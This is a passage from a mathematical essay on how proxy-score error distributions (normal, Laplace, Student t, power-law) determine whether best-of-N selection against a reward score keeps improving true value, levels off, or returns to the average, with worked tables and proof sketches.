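The logarithm of this factor is the change in ln f over a step of length d that starts at s − v. When ln f is concave, this change never shrinks as the starting point moves left, which is where a larger v puts it. So the factor never falls as v increases, and a higher score shifts weight from low true values to high ones. In the normal world, raising the score by 1 multiplies the relative weight of each true value v by e^v, so options worth 3 gain on options worth 2 by a factor of about 2.7.

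Economists call this the monotone likelihood ratio property. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) notes that independent log-concave noise guarantees it whatever the distribution of the true value. *Nonparametric Empirical Bayes Confidence Intervals* (2026) uses it to show that the median and every other quantile of the true value, not only its average, stay the same or rise with the score. In best-of-N, drawing more options can't lower the winner's score, so more draws never reduce the winner's expected true value, although with exponential error they can stop increasing it.

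For normal error, Gui and colleagues also give the rate of improvement. The slope of expected true value against score is

Var(V | U) / Var(X),

whatever the distribution of V. A higher score is worth most where options with the same score still differ a lot in true value. In the normal world the slope is ½ divided by 1, which agrees with the earlier formula.

Gui and colleagues also prove a converse. For any error density that is not log-concave, there is a distribution of true value, with only two possible levels, for which the average true value at a given score falls as the score rises over some range.

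Such a fall can happen even when errors are small. *A Bias of Screening* (Lagziel and Lehrer, 2019) gives the example of a journal whose papers have true grades of C+ (10%), B− (40%), B+ (40%) and A− (10%). Referees grade 80% of papers correctly, 10% two steps too high and 10% two steps too low, regardless of quality. If the editor accepts papers graded A− or above, 13% get in, and 9 in 13 of those are truly A−. If the editor accepts only papers graded A or above, 5% get in, and just 1 in 5 of those is truly A−. The higher threshold excludes every paper that the referees correctly graded A−, leaving only papers they overrated.

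Lagziel and Lehrer prove that for any bounded true value that varies, some independent, symmetric error produces this effect. The average can fall from nearly the best possible to the average of all papers, even if the error's variance is tiny. But the fall can't be larger than the gap between the largest and smallest errors, so it is small if every error is small.

The difference between eventual and steady improvement can matter a great deal in practice. Suppose that V is standard normal and the error, independent of V, is normal with a standard deviation of 0.5 for 90% of options and 5 for the other 10%. This error satisfies the condition of the theorem, so expected true value eventually grows without limit as the score rises, but the error isn't log-concave. At a score of 2.5, most options have the error with the smaller standard deviation, and the expected true value is 1.6. At a score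 of 5, almost all have the larger one, and the expected true value is only 0.2. It does not return to 1.6 until the score reaches about 42, which roughly one option in 10^17 exceeds, so no realistic selection would get past the dip.

### Falling correlation and rising value

In the normal world, true value keeps rising with the score, yet the correlation between the two goes to zero among the top scorers. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove this for any independent normal V and X. If r is the standard deviation of the error divided by that of the true value, the correlation within the top fraction q of scores is approximately

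1 / (r√(2 ln(1/q)))

when q is very small. They call this a very weak form of Goodhart's law, because the correlation falls so slowly.

The running example shows how the two facts fit together:

| Options kept | Average true value | Standard deviation of scores | Correlation of score and true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| Top 10% | 1.2 | 0.58 | 0.38 |
| Top 1% | 1.9 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
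| Top 0.01% | 2.8 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Top 0.0001% | 3.5 | 0.27 | 0.19 |

The correlation within a group measures how well differences in score explain differences in true value between its members. As the threshold rises, the scores of the options that pass cluster just above it. Each extra point of score still predicts half a point more true value, but the scores differ by only a fraction of a point. The part of true value that the score cannot explain, R in the earlier derivation, still has a standard deviation of 0.71, so it accounts for nearly all the differences in true value within the group. The group's average true value still rises because every member has a high score.

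An average option in the top 0.01% is worth 2.8, compared with 0 for an average option from the source. Within that top group, however, the scores are a poor guide to which options are best, so someone who looked only there might wrongly conclude that the model had stopped working.

When errors are small, the correlation persists at much smaller values of q. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that it stays substantial as long as q is above about e^(−1/(2r²)), where r is the error's standard deviation divided by the true value's. If r is 0.1, that limit is about 2 × 10^−22, and the correlation there is still about 0.7.

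In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) use "benign" for the case where the correlation goes to zero but expected true value approaches the highest value possible, or grows without limit if there is none. They show that this also happens when V and X are jointly normal and correlated, provided that V has the larger variance. When the error is independent, V doesn't need the larger variance, because Var(V)/(Var(V) + Var(X)) is positive either way.

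## Heavy-tailed error that is independent of true value

With normal errors, expected true value is half the score, however high the score. With Student's t errors of the same variance, expected true value rises at first as the score increases, then falls back towards the average.

The Student world's error has density (2/π)/(1 + x²)². An option with score s and true value v must have an error of s − v, so the expected true value at score s is the average of v with weights proportional to

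e^(−v²/2) / (1 + (s − v)²)².

Numerical integration gives these values:

| Score | Expected true value, normal error | Expected true value, Student error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.24 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.51 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.34 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.42 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 0.20 |

For scores up to about 3, the Student world does slightly better than the normal world, because most of its errors are smaller. Above that, its scores become weaker and weaker evidence of a high true value. High scores are also far more common in the Student world, and about one option in 4,500 scores above 10, compared with fewer than one in a trillion in the normal world.

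Expected true value falls because heavy-tailed error makes a very high score more likely to come from a large error than from a high true value. For example, an option can score 10 with a true value of 5 and an error of 5, or with a true value of 0 and an error of 10. A true value of 5 is about 270,000 times less likely than a true value of 0, but with Student-t error, an error of 10 is only about 15 times less likely than an error of 5. The combination with a true value of 0 is therefore about 18,000 times as likely as the even split. With normal error, the even split is far more likely.

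Better options keep a small advantage. To reach the same score s, an option worth one point more needs an error one point smaller. The error's density falls like 1/x⁴, so the smaller error is more likely by a fraction of about 4/s. Since V has variance 1, this raises the expected true value at score s to about 4/s. The average true value of all options above a threshold t is about 3/t, because the tail T falls like 1/x³. More generally, for a power-law error with index a and a true value with light tails, this average exceeds that of a random draw by about a × Var(V)/t when t is large.

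As N grows, the winner's score grows like N^(1/a), so the advantage shrinks slowly toward zero, like N^(−1/a). Gui and colleagues prove this rate for bounded true value and Student t error, where a is the number of degrees of freedom. In their simulations with N up to 512, true value rose and then fell for errors with 2.5, 3, 4 and 6 degrees of freedom. With 30 degrees of freedom it was still rising at N = 512, although in theory it must eventually return to the average. At that N, the factor N^(−1/a) is 0.08 for 2.5 degrees of freedom and 0.81 for 30. More accurate scores made the fall later and smaller but did not prevent it.

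### When selection ends up achieving nothing

Kwa and colleagues prove that this return to the average happens for a wide class of errors. Suppose that:

- X and V are independent, and V has a finite mean;
- X is subexponential;
- for some p greater than 1, t^p × P(V > t) / T(t) → 0 as t grows.

Then E[V | U > t] → E[V] as the threshold t rises, which is catastrophic Goodhart.

The third condition requires the tail of V to be lighter than the error's by more than a factor of t. If V is bounded or normal, any power-law, lognormal or stretched exponential error meets this condition. The limit is the same whether the error's standard deviation is 0.001 or 1,000, but the threshold needed to get close to it is very different.

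As with light tails, the result carries over to best-of-N, where the winner's expected true value is an average over thresholds.

It also settles a question that El-Mhamdi and Hoang left open. They computed expected true value numerically for a uniform V and a lognormal error, and found that it seemed to rise, fall and then rise again to a new high. They warned that rounding errors might have distorted the computation. Because the lognormal is subexponential and V is bounded, expected true value must approach the average of V as the threshold rises, whatever it does at intermediate thresholds.

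### The proof in four regions

An option with true value v passes the threshold with probability T(t − v). Dividing by T(t), the probability for an option worth 0, gives its relative chance of passing:

Q(v) = T(t − v) / T(t).

The average true value of the options that pass is E[V Q(V)] / E[Q(V)]. The proof shows that the numerator tends to E[V] and the denominator to 1, so the average tends to E[V].

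It needs a distance h that grows with t, but slowly enough that T(t − h)/T(t) and T(t + h)/T(t) both tend to 1. Such a distance exists because subexponential distributions are long-tailed. For a power law, h = √t works.

It also needs the ratio

A(t) = P(V > t) × E[V | V > t] / T(t),

which compares the true value supplied by options good enough to pass without any error with the chance of passing on error alone. The third condition makes A(t) go to 0. The numerator equals t × P(V > t) plus the integral of P(V > v) from t to infinity. For large v, P(V > v) is below T(v)/v^p, so the first part is at most T(t) × t^(1−p) and the second at most T(t) × t^(1−p)/(p − 1). Since p is greater than 1, both are negligible beside T(t).

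Now split the options by true value.

1. **V below −h.** These options are less likely to pass than an option worth 0, so Q is below 1. Their contribution to E[V Q(V)] is no larger than their contribution to E[V], which vanishes as h grows because V has a finite mean.

2. **V between −h and h.** Here Q is close to 1 throughout, so the threshold hardly favours good options over bad ones. This region contains nearly all options, and its contribution tends to E[V].

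3. **V between h and t − h.** To pass, such an option needs an error above h as well, so both parts of the score must be large. For two draws from the error's own distribution, the probability that both exceed h and their sum exceeds t is negligible beside T(t), because a single big jump is so much more likely. The same is true when V replaces one of the draws, even if each option counts in proportion to its true value, because A(t) goes to 0.

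4. **V above t − h.** These options pass with little or no help from error. Q is at most 1/T(t), so their contribution is at most about A(t − h), which goes to 0.

The same steps without the factor V show that E[Q(V)] tends to 1.

In region 3, Kwa and colleagues replace V by its upper limit t instead of counting each option at its own true value. This step requires P(V > z)/T(z) to be of order 1/t at every level z above h, but the third condition guarantees this only for levels close to t. Counting each option at its own true value repairs the proof, so the theorem still holds.

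In the Student world with t = 20 and h = 3, region 2 contains 99.7% of all options and about 99.7% of those that pass. Across this region, Q rises only from about 0.66 to 1.63, which still lifts the average true value to 0.15. The lift shrinks as t grows and Q flattens.

### Why a higher score can point to a worse option

Among the top scorers, the correlation between score and true value can turn negative before their average true value returns to the overall average. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove this when the true value V is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and the error follows a power law with finite variance.

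For comparison, suppose the error is exponential with mean m. Once the threshold t is above 1, every option needs a positive error to pass, and an option with true value v needs an error above t − v. When an exponential error exceeds a level, it does so by m on average, whatever the level. Good and bad options therefore clear the threshold by the same average margin, and score and true value are uncorrelated among those that pass. Their average true value stays at 1/(1 − e^(−1/m)) − m for every threshold above 1. With m = 0.1 it is 0.90, so selection works well, but a higher threshold doesn't improve the average.

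A power-law error behaves differently, because its average margin grows with the level. Given that an error with index a exceeds x, it exceeds x by x/(a − 1) on average. The expected score of an option that passes with true value v is therefore

t + (t − v)/(a − 1),

which falls as v rises. A worse option needs a larger error to pass, and larger errors overshoot by more.

Take an index of 3 and a smallest error of 0.01. The errors are so small that the correlation between score and true value over all options is above 0.999. The formulas above give exact results for the options that pass:

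| Threshold | Options above it | Average true value | Correlation of score and true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 1 in 200 | 0.99 | −0.40 |
| 1.1 | 1 in 20,000 | 0.92 | −0.30 |
| 2 | 1 in 2.7 million | 0.67 | −0.11 |
| 10 | 1 in 850 million | 0.53 | −0.02 |

In the first row, the options kept are almost the best available, but within that group a higher score tends to mean a worse option. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that as the errors shrink, the correlation at this threshold tends to −1/(a − 1) when a is above 3, and to −√((a − 2)/(2(a − 1))) when a is between 2 and 3. The most negative value is −1/2, when a is close to 3. As the fraction kept, q, goes to 0, the correlation goes to 0 like −q^(1/a).

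They call a negative correlation the strong form of Goodhart's law and describe maximizing the score in this case as harmful. It is harmful only compared with using a lower threshold, since even in the last row the average true value is above the 0.5 average of a random draw.

### When true value is heavy-tailed too

Some options are worth vastly more than others, as with start-up companies or research ideas. A very high score may then come from a huge true value or a huge error. If true value and error are both subexponential, the score almost certainly comes from just one of them.

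Suppose true value V and error X both follow power laws, with index b for V and index a for X. The probability that V alone exceeds t is then proportional to t^(−b), and the probability that X alone exceeds t is proportional to t^(−a).

If b is smaller than a, true value has the heavier tail. The share of top scorers that score high because of error goes to zero, and expected true value grows in proportion to the threshold. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the correlation among top scorers then tends to 1 if both variances are finite.

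If the tail indices are equal, neither true value nor error dominates at high scores. Suppose the tails are (c/t)^a for true value and (d/t)^a for error, where c and d are their scales. A top score is then nearly all value or nearly all error, with odds of c^a to d^a. With an index of 3, the odds are 8 to 1 in favour of value if value has twice the scale of error, and 8 to 1 against if error has twice the scale of value. Expected true value is a fixed fraction of the score, as it is when both are normally distributed, but few individual options are worth close to that expected value. When the odds are 8 to 1 against and the score is 900, the expected true value is about 100, but hardly any option with that score is worth close to 100.

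If b is greater than a, error has the heavier tail, and the share of top scorers that owe their position to true value goes to zero. It is tempting to conclude that expected true value must return to the average, but that is wrong when b exceeds a by less than 1. The few options that pass on true value are worth more than t each, and they can become more valuable faster than they become rare. For power laws with a smallest value of 1, the ratio A(t) from the proof is

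A(t) = b/(b − 1) × t^(a + 1 − b),

which grows without limit when b is less than a + 1.

For example, let a = 3 and b = 3.5. The average option is worth 1.4.

| Threshold | Options above it that owe their score to true value | Average true value of options above it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9% | 14 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 140 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 1,400 |

At a threshold of one million, 999 of every 1,000 winners are ordinary options with enormous errors, and the median winner is worth about 1.2, the same as the median option in the source. The remaining winner is worth over a million, which raises the average to 1,400. An investor who makes thousands of such choices would do very well on average, but someone who chooses once would almost certainly get an ordinary option.

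El-Mhamdi and Hoang give the growth rate for this middle case in an equation in their appendix, but their main theorem covers only the correlation. They claim that the correlation among top scorers is negative whenever b exceeds a by up to 2, but they prove this only for differences above 1. For smaller differences, the same formula gives a positive correlation, which is consistent with an expected true value that keeps rising.

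The condition p > 1 in the theorem of Kwa and colleagues is therefore essential. For two power laws, it requires b to exceed a by more than 1. If b exceeds a by exactly 1, A(t) tends to a constant and expected true value levels off above the average. For example, with a = 3, b = 4 and smallest values of 1, the average true value is 1.33 and the expected true value approaches 2.67.

| Indices | Source of nearly all top scores | Expected true value as the threshold t rises |
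|---|---|---|
| b less than a | True value | Grows in proportion to t |
| b equal to a | Either, at fixed odds | Grows in proportion to t |
| b between a and a + 1 | Error | Grows more slowly than t, without limit |
| b equal to a + 1 | Error | Levels off above the average |
| b greater than a + 1 | Error | Returns to the average |

Kwa and colleagues also ran their best-of-N simulation with three heavy-tailed error distributions, a lognormal and Student t distributions with 3 and 5 degrees of freedom. V was again normal or Student t with 10 degrees of freedom. In all six combinations, the winner's true value rose and then began to fall as N grew. They also tried a Lévy distribution, whose tail falls like x^(−1/2), so slowly that its mean is infinite. With that error, the winner's true value never rose noticeably above the average.

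One of the six combinations falls outside the theorem because it pairs a lognormal error with a true value that follows a Student t distribution with 10 degrees of freedom. That t distribution has a power-law tail with index 10, and every power-law tail is eventually heavier than a lognormal one. The true value of the top-scoring choice must therefore eventually rise again and grow without limit as N increases. But if the lognormal has the same shape as the standard example e^Z, the two tails do not cross until N is around 10^60, so the decline seen in the simulation holds for any practical N.

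### Why independent error never makes selection worse than random

However heavy its tail, an independent error cannot make the options above a threshold worse on average than a random draw. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* gives a short proof. Fix the error at some value x. An option with that error passes if V > t − x, and because V is independent of X, knowing the error says nothing else about V. Therefore

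E[V | X = x, U > t] = E[V | V > t − x] ≥ E[V].

Discarding the options below some level cannot lower the average, so the inequality holds for every x. It therefore also holds after averaging over the errors of the options that pass. V only needs to have a finite mean.

The same argument gives a stronger result. An option above the threshold is at least as likely as a random draw to have a true value above any level c, because discarding options with low true values cannot reduce the share of the remaining options worth more than c. So someone who only wants to avoid disasters is also no worse off. Both results extend to best-of-N by averaging over thresholds.

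The guarantee applies to the average over all options that score above a threshold, and it can fail at a particular score. Suppose that V is standard normal and the error is +10 or −10 with equal probability. An option that scores exactly 5 has a true value of either −5 or 15, and −5 is vastly more likely. Yet the average true value of all options that score above 5 is slightly above zero, because they include every option with an error of +10 and a true value above −5.

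The proof does not work if error depends on true value.

### How statisticians treat an extreme observation

Bayesian statisticians studied a closely related problem, how far one extreme measurement should change an estimate, decades before anyone applied it to reward models. Here, V is the unknown quantity, X is the measurement error and U is the measurement. The prior is the distribution of V before the measurement, and the posterior is the distribution of V given U.

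If the prior and the error are both normal, the posterior mean is a weighted average of the prior mean and the measurement, however far apart they are. In the normal world, a measurement of 100 gives an estimate of 50, a value that both the prior and the error distribution make extremely unlikely. *Bayesian Robustness Modeling* (2006) credits Bruno de Finetti with observing in 1961 that heavy-tailed distributions behave differently, and Dennis Lindley with describing the effect in 1968. In 1973, Philip Dawid gave conditions under which the posterior rejects an outlier when the unknown is a location parameter, one that only shifts the measurement, as V does here.

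This happens for the same reason that expected true value fell in the Student world. The posterior weight of each true value v is proportional to its prior weight times f(s − v), where f is the error's density and s is the measurement. If f(s − v)/f(s) tends to 1 as s grows, an extreme measurement barely changes the relative weights, and with a light enough prior the posterior returns to the prior. With a normal prior and Student error, a measurement of 3 gives an estimate of 1.51, but a measurement of 20 gives only 0.20. If the prior is heavy-tailed and the error is normal, the estimate instead stays close to an extreme measurement.

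Anthony O'Hagan extended this line of work in 1979, and a large literature followed. O'Hagan and Pericchi review fifty years of it in *Bayesian Heavy-tailed Models and Conflict Resolution* (2012). They treat the problem as a conflict between sources of information, which a model can resolve by rejecting one of them. Proofs exist for models with one or many location and scale parameters, but O'Hagan and Pericchi note that these models are far simpler than the ones statisticians routinely use. *Modelling conflicting information* (2012) uses subexponential distributions, the same class as in the theorem of Kwa and colleagues, and considers groups of outliers.

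The Bayesian result is about one exact score, U = s, and depends on the error's density, while the selection theorem is about every score above a threshold, U > t, and depends only on the error's tail. They can therefore lead to different conclusions. For example, let V be uniform between 0 and 1 and let the error be a whole number with a power-law tail. A score of 1,000.9 can only come from a true value of 0.9, so even an extreme score reveals V exactly. But the options that score above 1,000 have an average true value of 0.5, the same as a random draw.

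In the middle case of the two power laws, where b exceeds a by less than 1, the distribution of V given a very high score approaches the prior. The mean of V given the score still grows without limit, because there is a tiny chance that the high score comes from a high V and not from error.

A statistician who models errors as heavy-tailed gives extreme measurements less weight, which protects the estimate from them. Selection by raw score has no such protection, because it picks the highest score however extreme it is. In the Student world, someone who knew the error distribution could rank options by their expected true value and would prefer a score of 3 to a score of 10, whereas best-of-N always picks the 10.

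## Where improvement ends and how much selection it takes

With normal error, expected true value keeps rising with the score, but with Student's t error it returns to the average. Exponential error falls between these cases. Gui and colleagues prove that, when V has a maximum and the error X is independent of V, the outcome in all three cases depends on how steeply the logarithm of the error's density falls at very large errors.

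### Two levels of true value

Suppose that V is 0 or 1 with equal probability, as for an answer that is as likely to be wrong as right. An option with score s has an error of s if V is 0 and an error of s − 1 if V is 1. If f is the error's density, the odds that V is 1 are

f(s − 1) / f(s).

The next table gives the resulting probability for three error distributions: standard normal, unit Laplace (a two-sided exponential, with density proportional to e^(−|x|)) and Student t with 3 degrees of freedom.

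| Score | Normal error | Laplace error | Student t error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 73% | 64% |
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% |
| 3 | 92% | 73% | 75% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 68% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 73% | 60% |
| 20 | nearly 100% | 73% | 55% |

These odds depend on the slope of the error, which at x is the rate at which −ln f(x) increases. The log odds are ln f(s − 1) − ln f(s), which equals the average slope between s − 1 and s. For the normal error, the slope at x is x, so the log odds are s − ½ and grow without limit. For the Laplace error, the slope is 1 at every positive x, so the odds stay at e to 1. For the Student t error, the slope is 4x/(3 + x²), which rises and then falls towards 0, so the odds return towards 1 to 1.

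The chance that V is 1 rises with the score s as long as the slope at s is greater than the slope at s − 1. For the Student t error, the chance peaks at 76%, at a score of about 2.3.

Scores above 5 are much rarer with some errors than with others. About one option in 62,000 scores that high with the normal error, compared with one in 160 with the Laplace error and one in 92 with the Student t error.

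### The general rule

With more than two levels of true value, the argument compares each level v with 0. A high score s multiplies the relative weight of v by f(s − v)/f(s). If the slope approaches a limit L as errors grow, this ratio approaches e^(Lv). When V is bounded, expected true value at very high scores therefore approaches

E[V e^(LV)] / E[e^(LV)],

an average of V that gives extra weight to better options. If L is 0, all the weights are equal and the result is the ordinary average. If L is infinite, the best options take all the weight and the result is the maximum of V. Any other L gives a plateau strictly between the two, provided that V varies at all.

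| Error at large x | Slope at x | Limit of the slope | Expected true value approaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation σ | x/σ² | Infinite | The maximum |
| Density like e^(−x^k), k above 1 | k x^(k−1) | Infinite | The maximum |
| Laplace or exponential, scale b | 1/b | 1/b | A plateau |
| Density like e^(−x^k), k below 1 | k x^(k−1) | 0 | The average |
| Power law, index a | (a + 1)/x | 0 | The average |
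| Student t, a degrees of freedom | about (a + 1)/x | 0 | The average |

The size of the errors affects the limit only when improvement ends at a plateau. In the example where V is 0 or 1, the plateau is 94% for a Laplace error with standard deviation 0.5 and 67% for one with standard deviation 2.

The rule assumes that the slope approaches a limit, which the earlier theorems about thresholds did not require. If the slope has a limit, −ln T(x), where T is the error's tail, has the same limiting slope. Gui and colleagues therefore suggest plotting the logarithm of the tail of the scores of low-value options. If those options all have a true value of 0, their scores equal their errors.

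Expected true value can decline for a long stretch even when the limiting slope is infinite. The mixture of two normal errors described earlier, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 5, has an infinite limiting slope, but expected true value falls from 1.6 to 0.2 before it recovers. This decline cannot happen if the slope never decreases, which is the same condition as log-concavity.

### Plateaus

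The plateau formula also works for some unbounded true values. Let V and X be exponential with rates 2 and 1, so that their averages are 0.5 and 1. At score s, the relative weight of a true value v between 0 and s is

e^(−2v) × e^(−(s − v)), which is proportional to e^(−v).

As the score s grows, the distribution of true value given s approaches an exponential distribution with rate 1, so expected true value levels off at 1, twice the average of a random draw. The exact expectation is 1 − s/(e^s − 1), which is already 0.97 at a score of 5.

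Exchanging the two rates makes the weight proportional to e^v, which favours the highest possible true values, and expected true value stays about 1 below the score however high the score goes. If the rates are equal, every split of the score is equally likely and expected true value is half the score. In general, when V has rate b and X has a smaller rate a, expected true value levels off at 1/(b − a), which grows without limit as the rates approach each other.

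Expected true value also levels off in the running example if the error is Laplace with variance 1. The limiting slope is then √2. Multiplying a standard normal density by e^(√2 v) moves its mean to √2, so the plateau is at about 1.41.

A plateau can begin early. For V uniform between 0 and 1 and an exponential error with mean m, El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that the plateau covers every fraction kept up to

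m(1 − e^(−1/m)),

which is close to m when m is small. With m = 0.1, keeping the top 0.001% of options is therefore no better than keeping the top 10%.

### How quickly each limit arrives

The number of draws worth taking differs greatly among the three outcomes. In the exponential example with m = 0.1, best-of-N is on the plateau once the winner's score exceeds 1, and further draws then add almost nothing. The chance that none of N draws scores above 1 is about 0.9^N, which is 35% for 10 draws and 0.5% for 50.

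Normal error rewards far more draws, but grudgingly. When V is uniform and the error has standard deviation σ, Gui and colleagues show that for large N the winner falls short of the maximum by about

σ / √(2 ln N).

Halving this shortfall requires raising N to its fourth power, for example from 100 to 100 million. If V is only 0 or 1, the shortfall shrinks faster, though still more slowly than any power of N. With the standard normal error of the first table, 94% of the top 1 in 83 options have a true value of 1. Reaching 99% requires keeping only about the top 1 in 39,000.

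The best N is small when the error follows a Student t distribution. With a degrees of freedom and scale σ, the slope of the error rises until the error reaches σ√a, then falls. If the range of V is small compared with σ√a, improvement ends near that error, and the fraction of errors above it depends only on a. The best N is roughly one over this fraction, which is 4, 11 and 26 for 1, 3 and 5 degrees of freedom. Exact calculation with V equal to 0 or 1 gives 5, 11 and between 22 and 24, whether σ is 1 or 3. Making the errors three times smaller therefore improves the winner but barely changes the best N.

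The decline after the peak is gradual. With 3 degrees of freedom and σ = 1, the winner has a true value of 1 about 66% of the time at N = 100, 58% at N = 1,000 and 52% at N = 100,000.

### The gain from one more draw

These results describe what happens as the winner's score rises. For a given N, it is easier to work with the calibration curve Q(u). The winner's expected true value is the average of Q(u) weighted by N u^(N−1), and comparing this average at N and N + 1 gives the effect of one more draw.

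A new option changes the result only if it outscores the current winner. When it does, expected true value changes by the difference in Q between the old winner's rank and the new one's. A given rank u lies between the two if all N earlier draws rank below u and the new draw ranks above it, which has probability u^N (1 − u). Adding up all the rises and falls of Q with these weights gives

gain from draw N + 1 = ∫ u^N (1 − u) dQ(u).

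The weight is largest at u = N/(N + 1), which is about 0.985 when N = 64. So the value of a 65th draw depends mainly on whether the calibration curve is rising or falling near the 98.5th percentile.

The same calculation works for a finite pool of options whose true values are known. Suppose that five options, ordered from lowest to highest score, have true values of 0, 0, 1, 1 and 0. If we draw N of them without replacement and choose the one with the highest score, its true value averaged over all possible draws is 0.4, 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0 for N from 1 to 5. We can therefore calculate the whole curve up to the size of the pool from one labelled pool, without running best-of-N separately for each N.

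### Why best-of-N cannot add turning points

If the calibration curve never falls, no gain is negative, so more draws never hurt. Suppose instead that the curve rises up to some rank c and then falls. Ranks below c then add to the gain, and ranks above c subtract from it. Dividing the gain by c^N keeps its sign and gives the contribution from each rank u a factor of (u/c)^N. As N grows, this factor shrinks below c and grows above it, so once a further draw stops helping, no later draw can help. For such a curve, the best N is the first one at which the next draw brings no gain.

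For curves with more turns, Gui and colleagues adapt the proof of Descartes' rule of signs, which says that a polynomial has at most as many positive roots as its coefficients have sign changes. We treat N as a continuous number and let c be the rank of the last turn.

1. Divide the gain by c^N and differentiate with respect to N. The result has the same form as before, except that the contribution from each rank u is multiplied by ln(u/c).
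2. This factor is negative below c and positive above it. All the signs below c flip, so the last change of sign disappears and the others remain.
3. Between any two zeros of a smooth function, its derivative has a zero. Differentiating therefore removes at most one zero.
4. Repeating the step once for each turn leaves an expression with a single sign, which has no zeros. The original gain therefore had at most as many zeros as the curve had turns.

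As N grows, the expected true value of the best-of-N winner can have fewer turning points than the curve Q. For example, let Q be 0 up to the median, 1 from there to the 60th percentile, 0.9 from there to the 70th, and 1 above that. Q dips and recovers, but the winner's expected true value rises with every increase in N.

Khalaf and colleagues state their result, at most one turn as N grows, for any bounded true value. That is too broad. Let Q be 1 between the 50th and 90th percentiles and in the top 0.1%, and 0 elsewhere. The winner's expected true value is then

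0.9^N − 0.5^N + 1 − 0.999^N,

which is 0.40 at N = 1, 0.61 at N = 3, 0.05 at N = 50 and 0.63 at N = 1,000. It rises, falls and rises again. The proof relies on a theorem about averages of a fixed function, but applies it to a function that changes with N. The conclusion does hold when the calibration curve turns at most once.

Even that condition can fail for ordinary reasons. Gui and colleagues point out that a set of questions may contain an easy group and a hard group whose calibration curves peak at different ranks. The average of the two curves can then have several turning points, even though each curve has only one.

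When there is a single peak, Khalaf and colleagues locate it by solving

∫ Q(u) (1 + N ln u) u^(N−1) du = 0.

The factor 1 + N ln u is positive only for ranks above e^(−1/N), roughly the top 1/N. The equation thus finds the N at which the top ranks stop being better than those just below them. Suppose that Q is 0 for the bottom half of scores, 1 for the next 49% and 0 for the top 1%. The solution is N = 6.2, and the best whole number is 6, which gives the winner an expected true value of 0.93. The fault in the top 1% outweighs the benefit of further draws well before N = 100, the point at which the top 1/N is the top 1%, because six draws already provide nearly all of the possible benefit.

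Khalaf and colleagues also sort the possible curves into four shapes: steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall, a fall followed by a rise, and steady decline. They infer the initial direction from the slope of Q at the lowest scores, but the change from one draw to two is the average of Q(u)(2u − 1), which depends on Q at all scores. Yano and colleagues find the same four shapes for right and wrong answers, and they determine the initial direction from accuracy on pairs, which is a sounder test.

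They also describe a case in which the top-scoring answer keeps a real chance of being right and a real chance of being wrong, however large N gets. They expect this to be very rare because normally distributed scores produce it only if right and wrong answers have identical distributions. With independent Laplace or Student t errors, however, it always happens, because right answers score higher only by a fixed amount, which is too little to make the top-scoring answer almost certainly right even at large N.

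### What simulations show by N = 512

Gui and colleagues checked the three-way rule in 162 simulated settings. They combined three distributions of true value, six correlations between score and true value from 0.5 to 0.95, and nine kinds of error: normal, Laplace, Student t with six different degrees of freedom, and an error proportional to V. In each setting they drew 20,000 sets of 512 options. They counted a decline only if the fall from the peak to N = 512 was statistically clear.

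With V uniform, the independent errors behaved as follows:

| Error | Result for N up to 512, across six correlations |
|---|---|
| Normal | Still rising in all six |
| Laplace | Level in five, highest at N = 512 in one |
| Student t, 2.5, 3, 4 or 6 degrees of freedom | Decline in all six for each |
| Student t, 10 degrees of freedom | On the border, with no clear decline |
| Student t, 30 degrees of freedom | Still rising in all six |

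With 2.5 degrees of freedom and V scaled to a standard deviation of 1, true value peaked at N = 12 when the correlation was 0.5 and had fallen by 0.50 at N = 512. At a correlation of 0.95, it peaked at N = 32 and fell by 0.30. With 6 degrees of freedom and a correlation of 0.95, it peaked at N = 128 and fell by only 0.02, which a less careful experiment would probably have missed.

The quality of the top-scoring choice returns to the average as N^(−1/a), where a is the error's degrees of freedom. With 30 degrees of freedom, quality would need about 512^12 draws, or 3 × 10^32, to fall back as far as it does with 2.5 degrees of freedom at N = 512. For any practical N, an error with 30 degrees of freedom therefore behaves like a normally distributed one.

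The distribution of true value, V, also affects how often a decline appears by N = 512. Among the 54 settings for each distribution, 36 have Student t errors and must eventually show a decline. One had appeared in 24 settings when V was uniform, 28 when V had two levels and 17 when V was normal. A normal V has no maximum, so very good options can still sometimes be chosen at scores where, with a bounded V, error would already determine the choice.

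Every error in these simulations was independent of the true value V, except the one proportional to V. When the spread of the error varies with V, the top-scoring choice can be worse than average even if the error is normally distributed.

### No finite test covers larger N

A model that improves at every N tested could have normal errors, Student t errors with 30 degrees of freedom, or normal errors for nearly all options and much worse errors for a few.

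Suppose a fraction h of options, chosen regardless of true value, have power-law error instead of normal error. This can change which option best-of-N returns only if at least one of the N draws belongs to that fraction, which has probability at most N × h. If h is one in a million, the winner's expected true value at N = 1,000 changes by at most 0.1% of the range of V. But at extreme scores the power-law errors outnumber the normal ones however small h is, so the limiting slope is 0. As N grows, the winner's expected true value therefore returns to the average, whereas with purely normal error it would approach the best possible value.

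Gui and colleagues conclude that even very good results up to a given N don't rule out a later return to the average. Halving h doubles the N at which this decline begins to show, so a longer test still leaves uncertainty about larger N. Their own tests on real reward models used at most 256 answers per question, so they can't rule out a decline beyond that number.

They recommend estimating the limiting slope directly, which uses information that the best-of-N curve leaves out. This estimate can reveal a heavy tail before selection reaches it, but it also involves extrapolation. If one option in a million has a power-law error, a plot of 10,000 scores will almost certainly include no such option. To be confident about much larger N, we have to know something about how the errors arise, such as a firm limit on their size.

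### Does correlation give a safe fraction?

It would be convenient if the correlation between score and true value were enough to say how far selection can safely go. El-Mhamdi and Hoang propose such a rule for heavy-tailed errors. If the correlation is ρ, the smallest safe fraction to keep is about

√(1/ρ² − 1),

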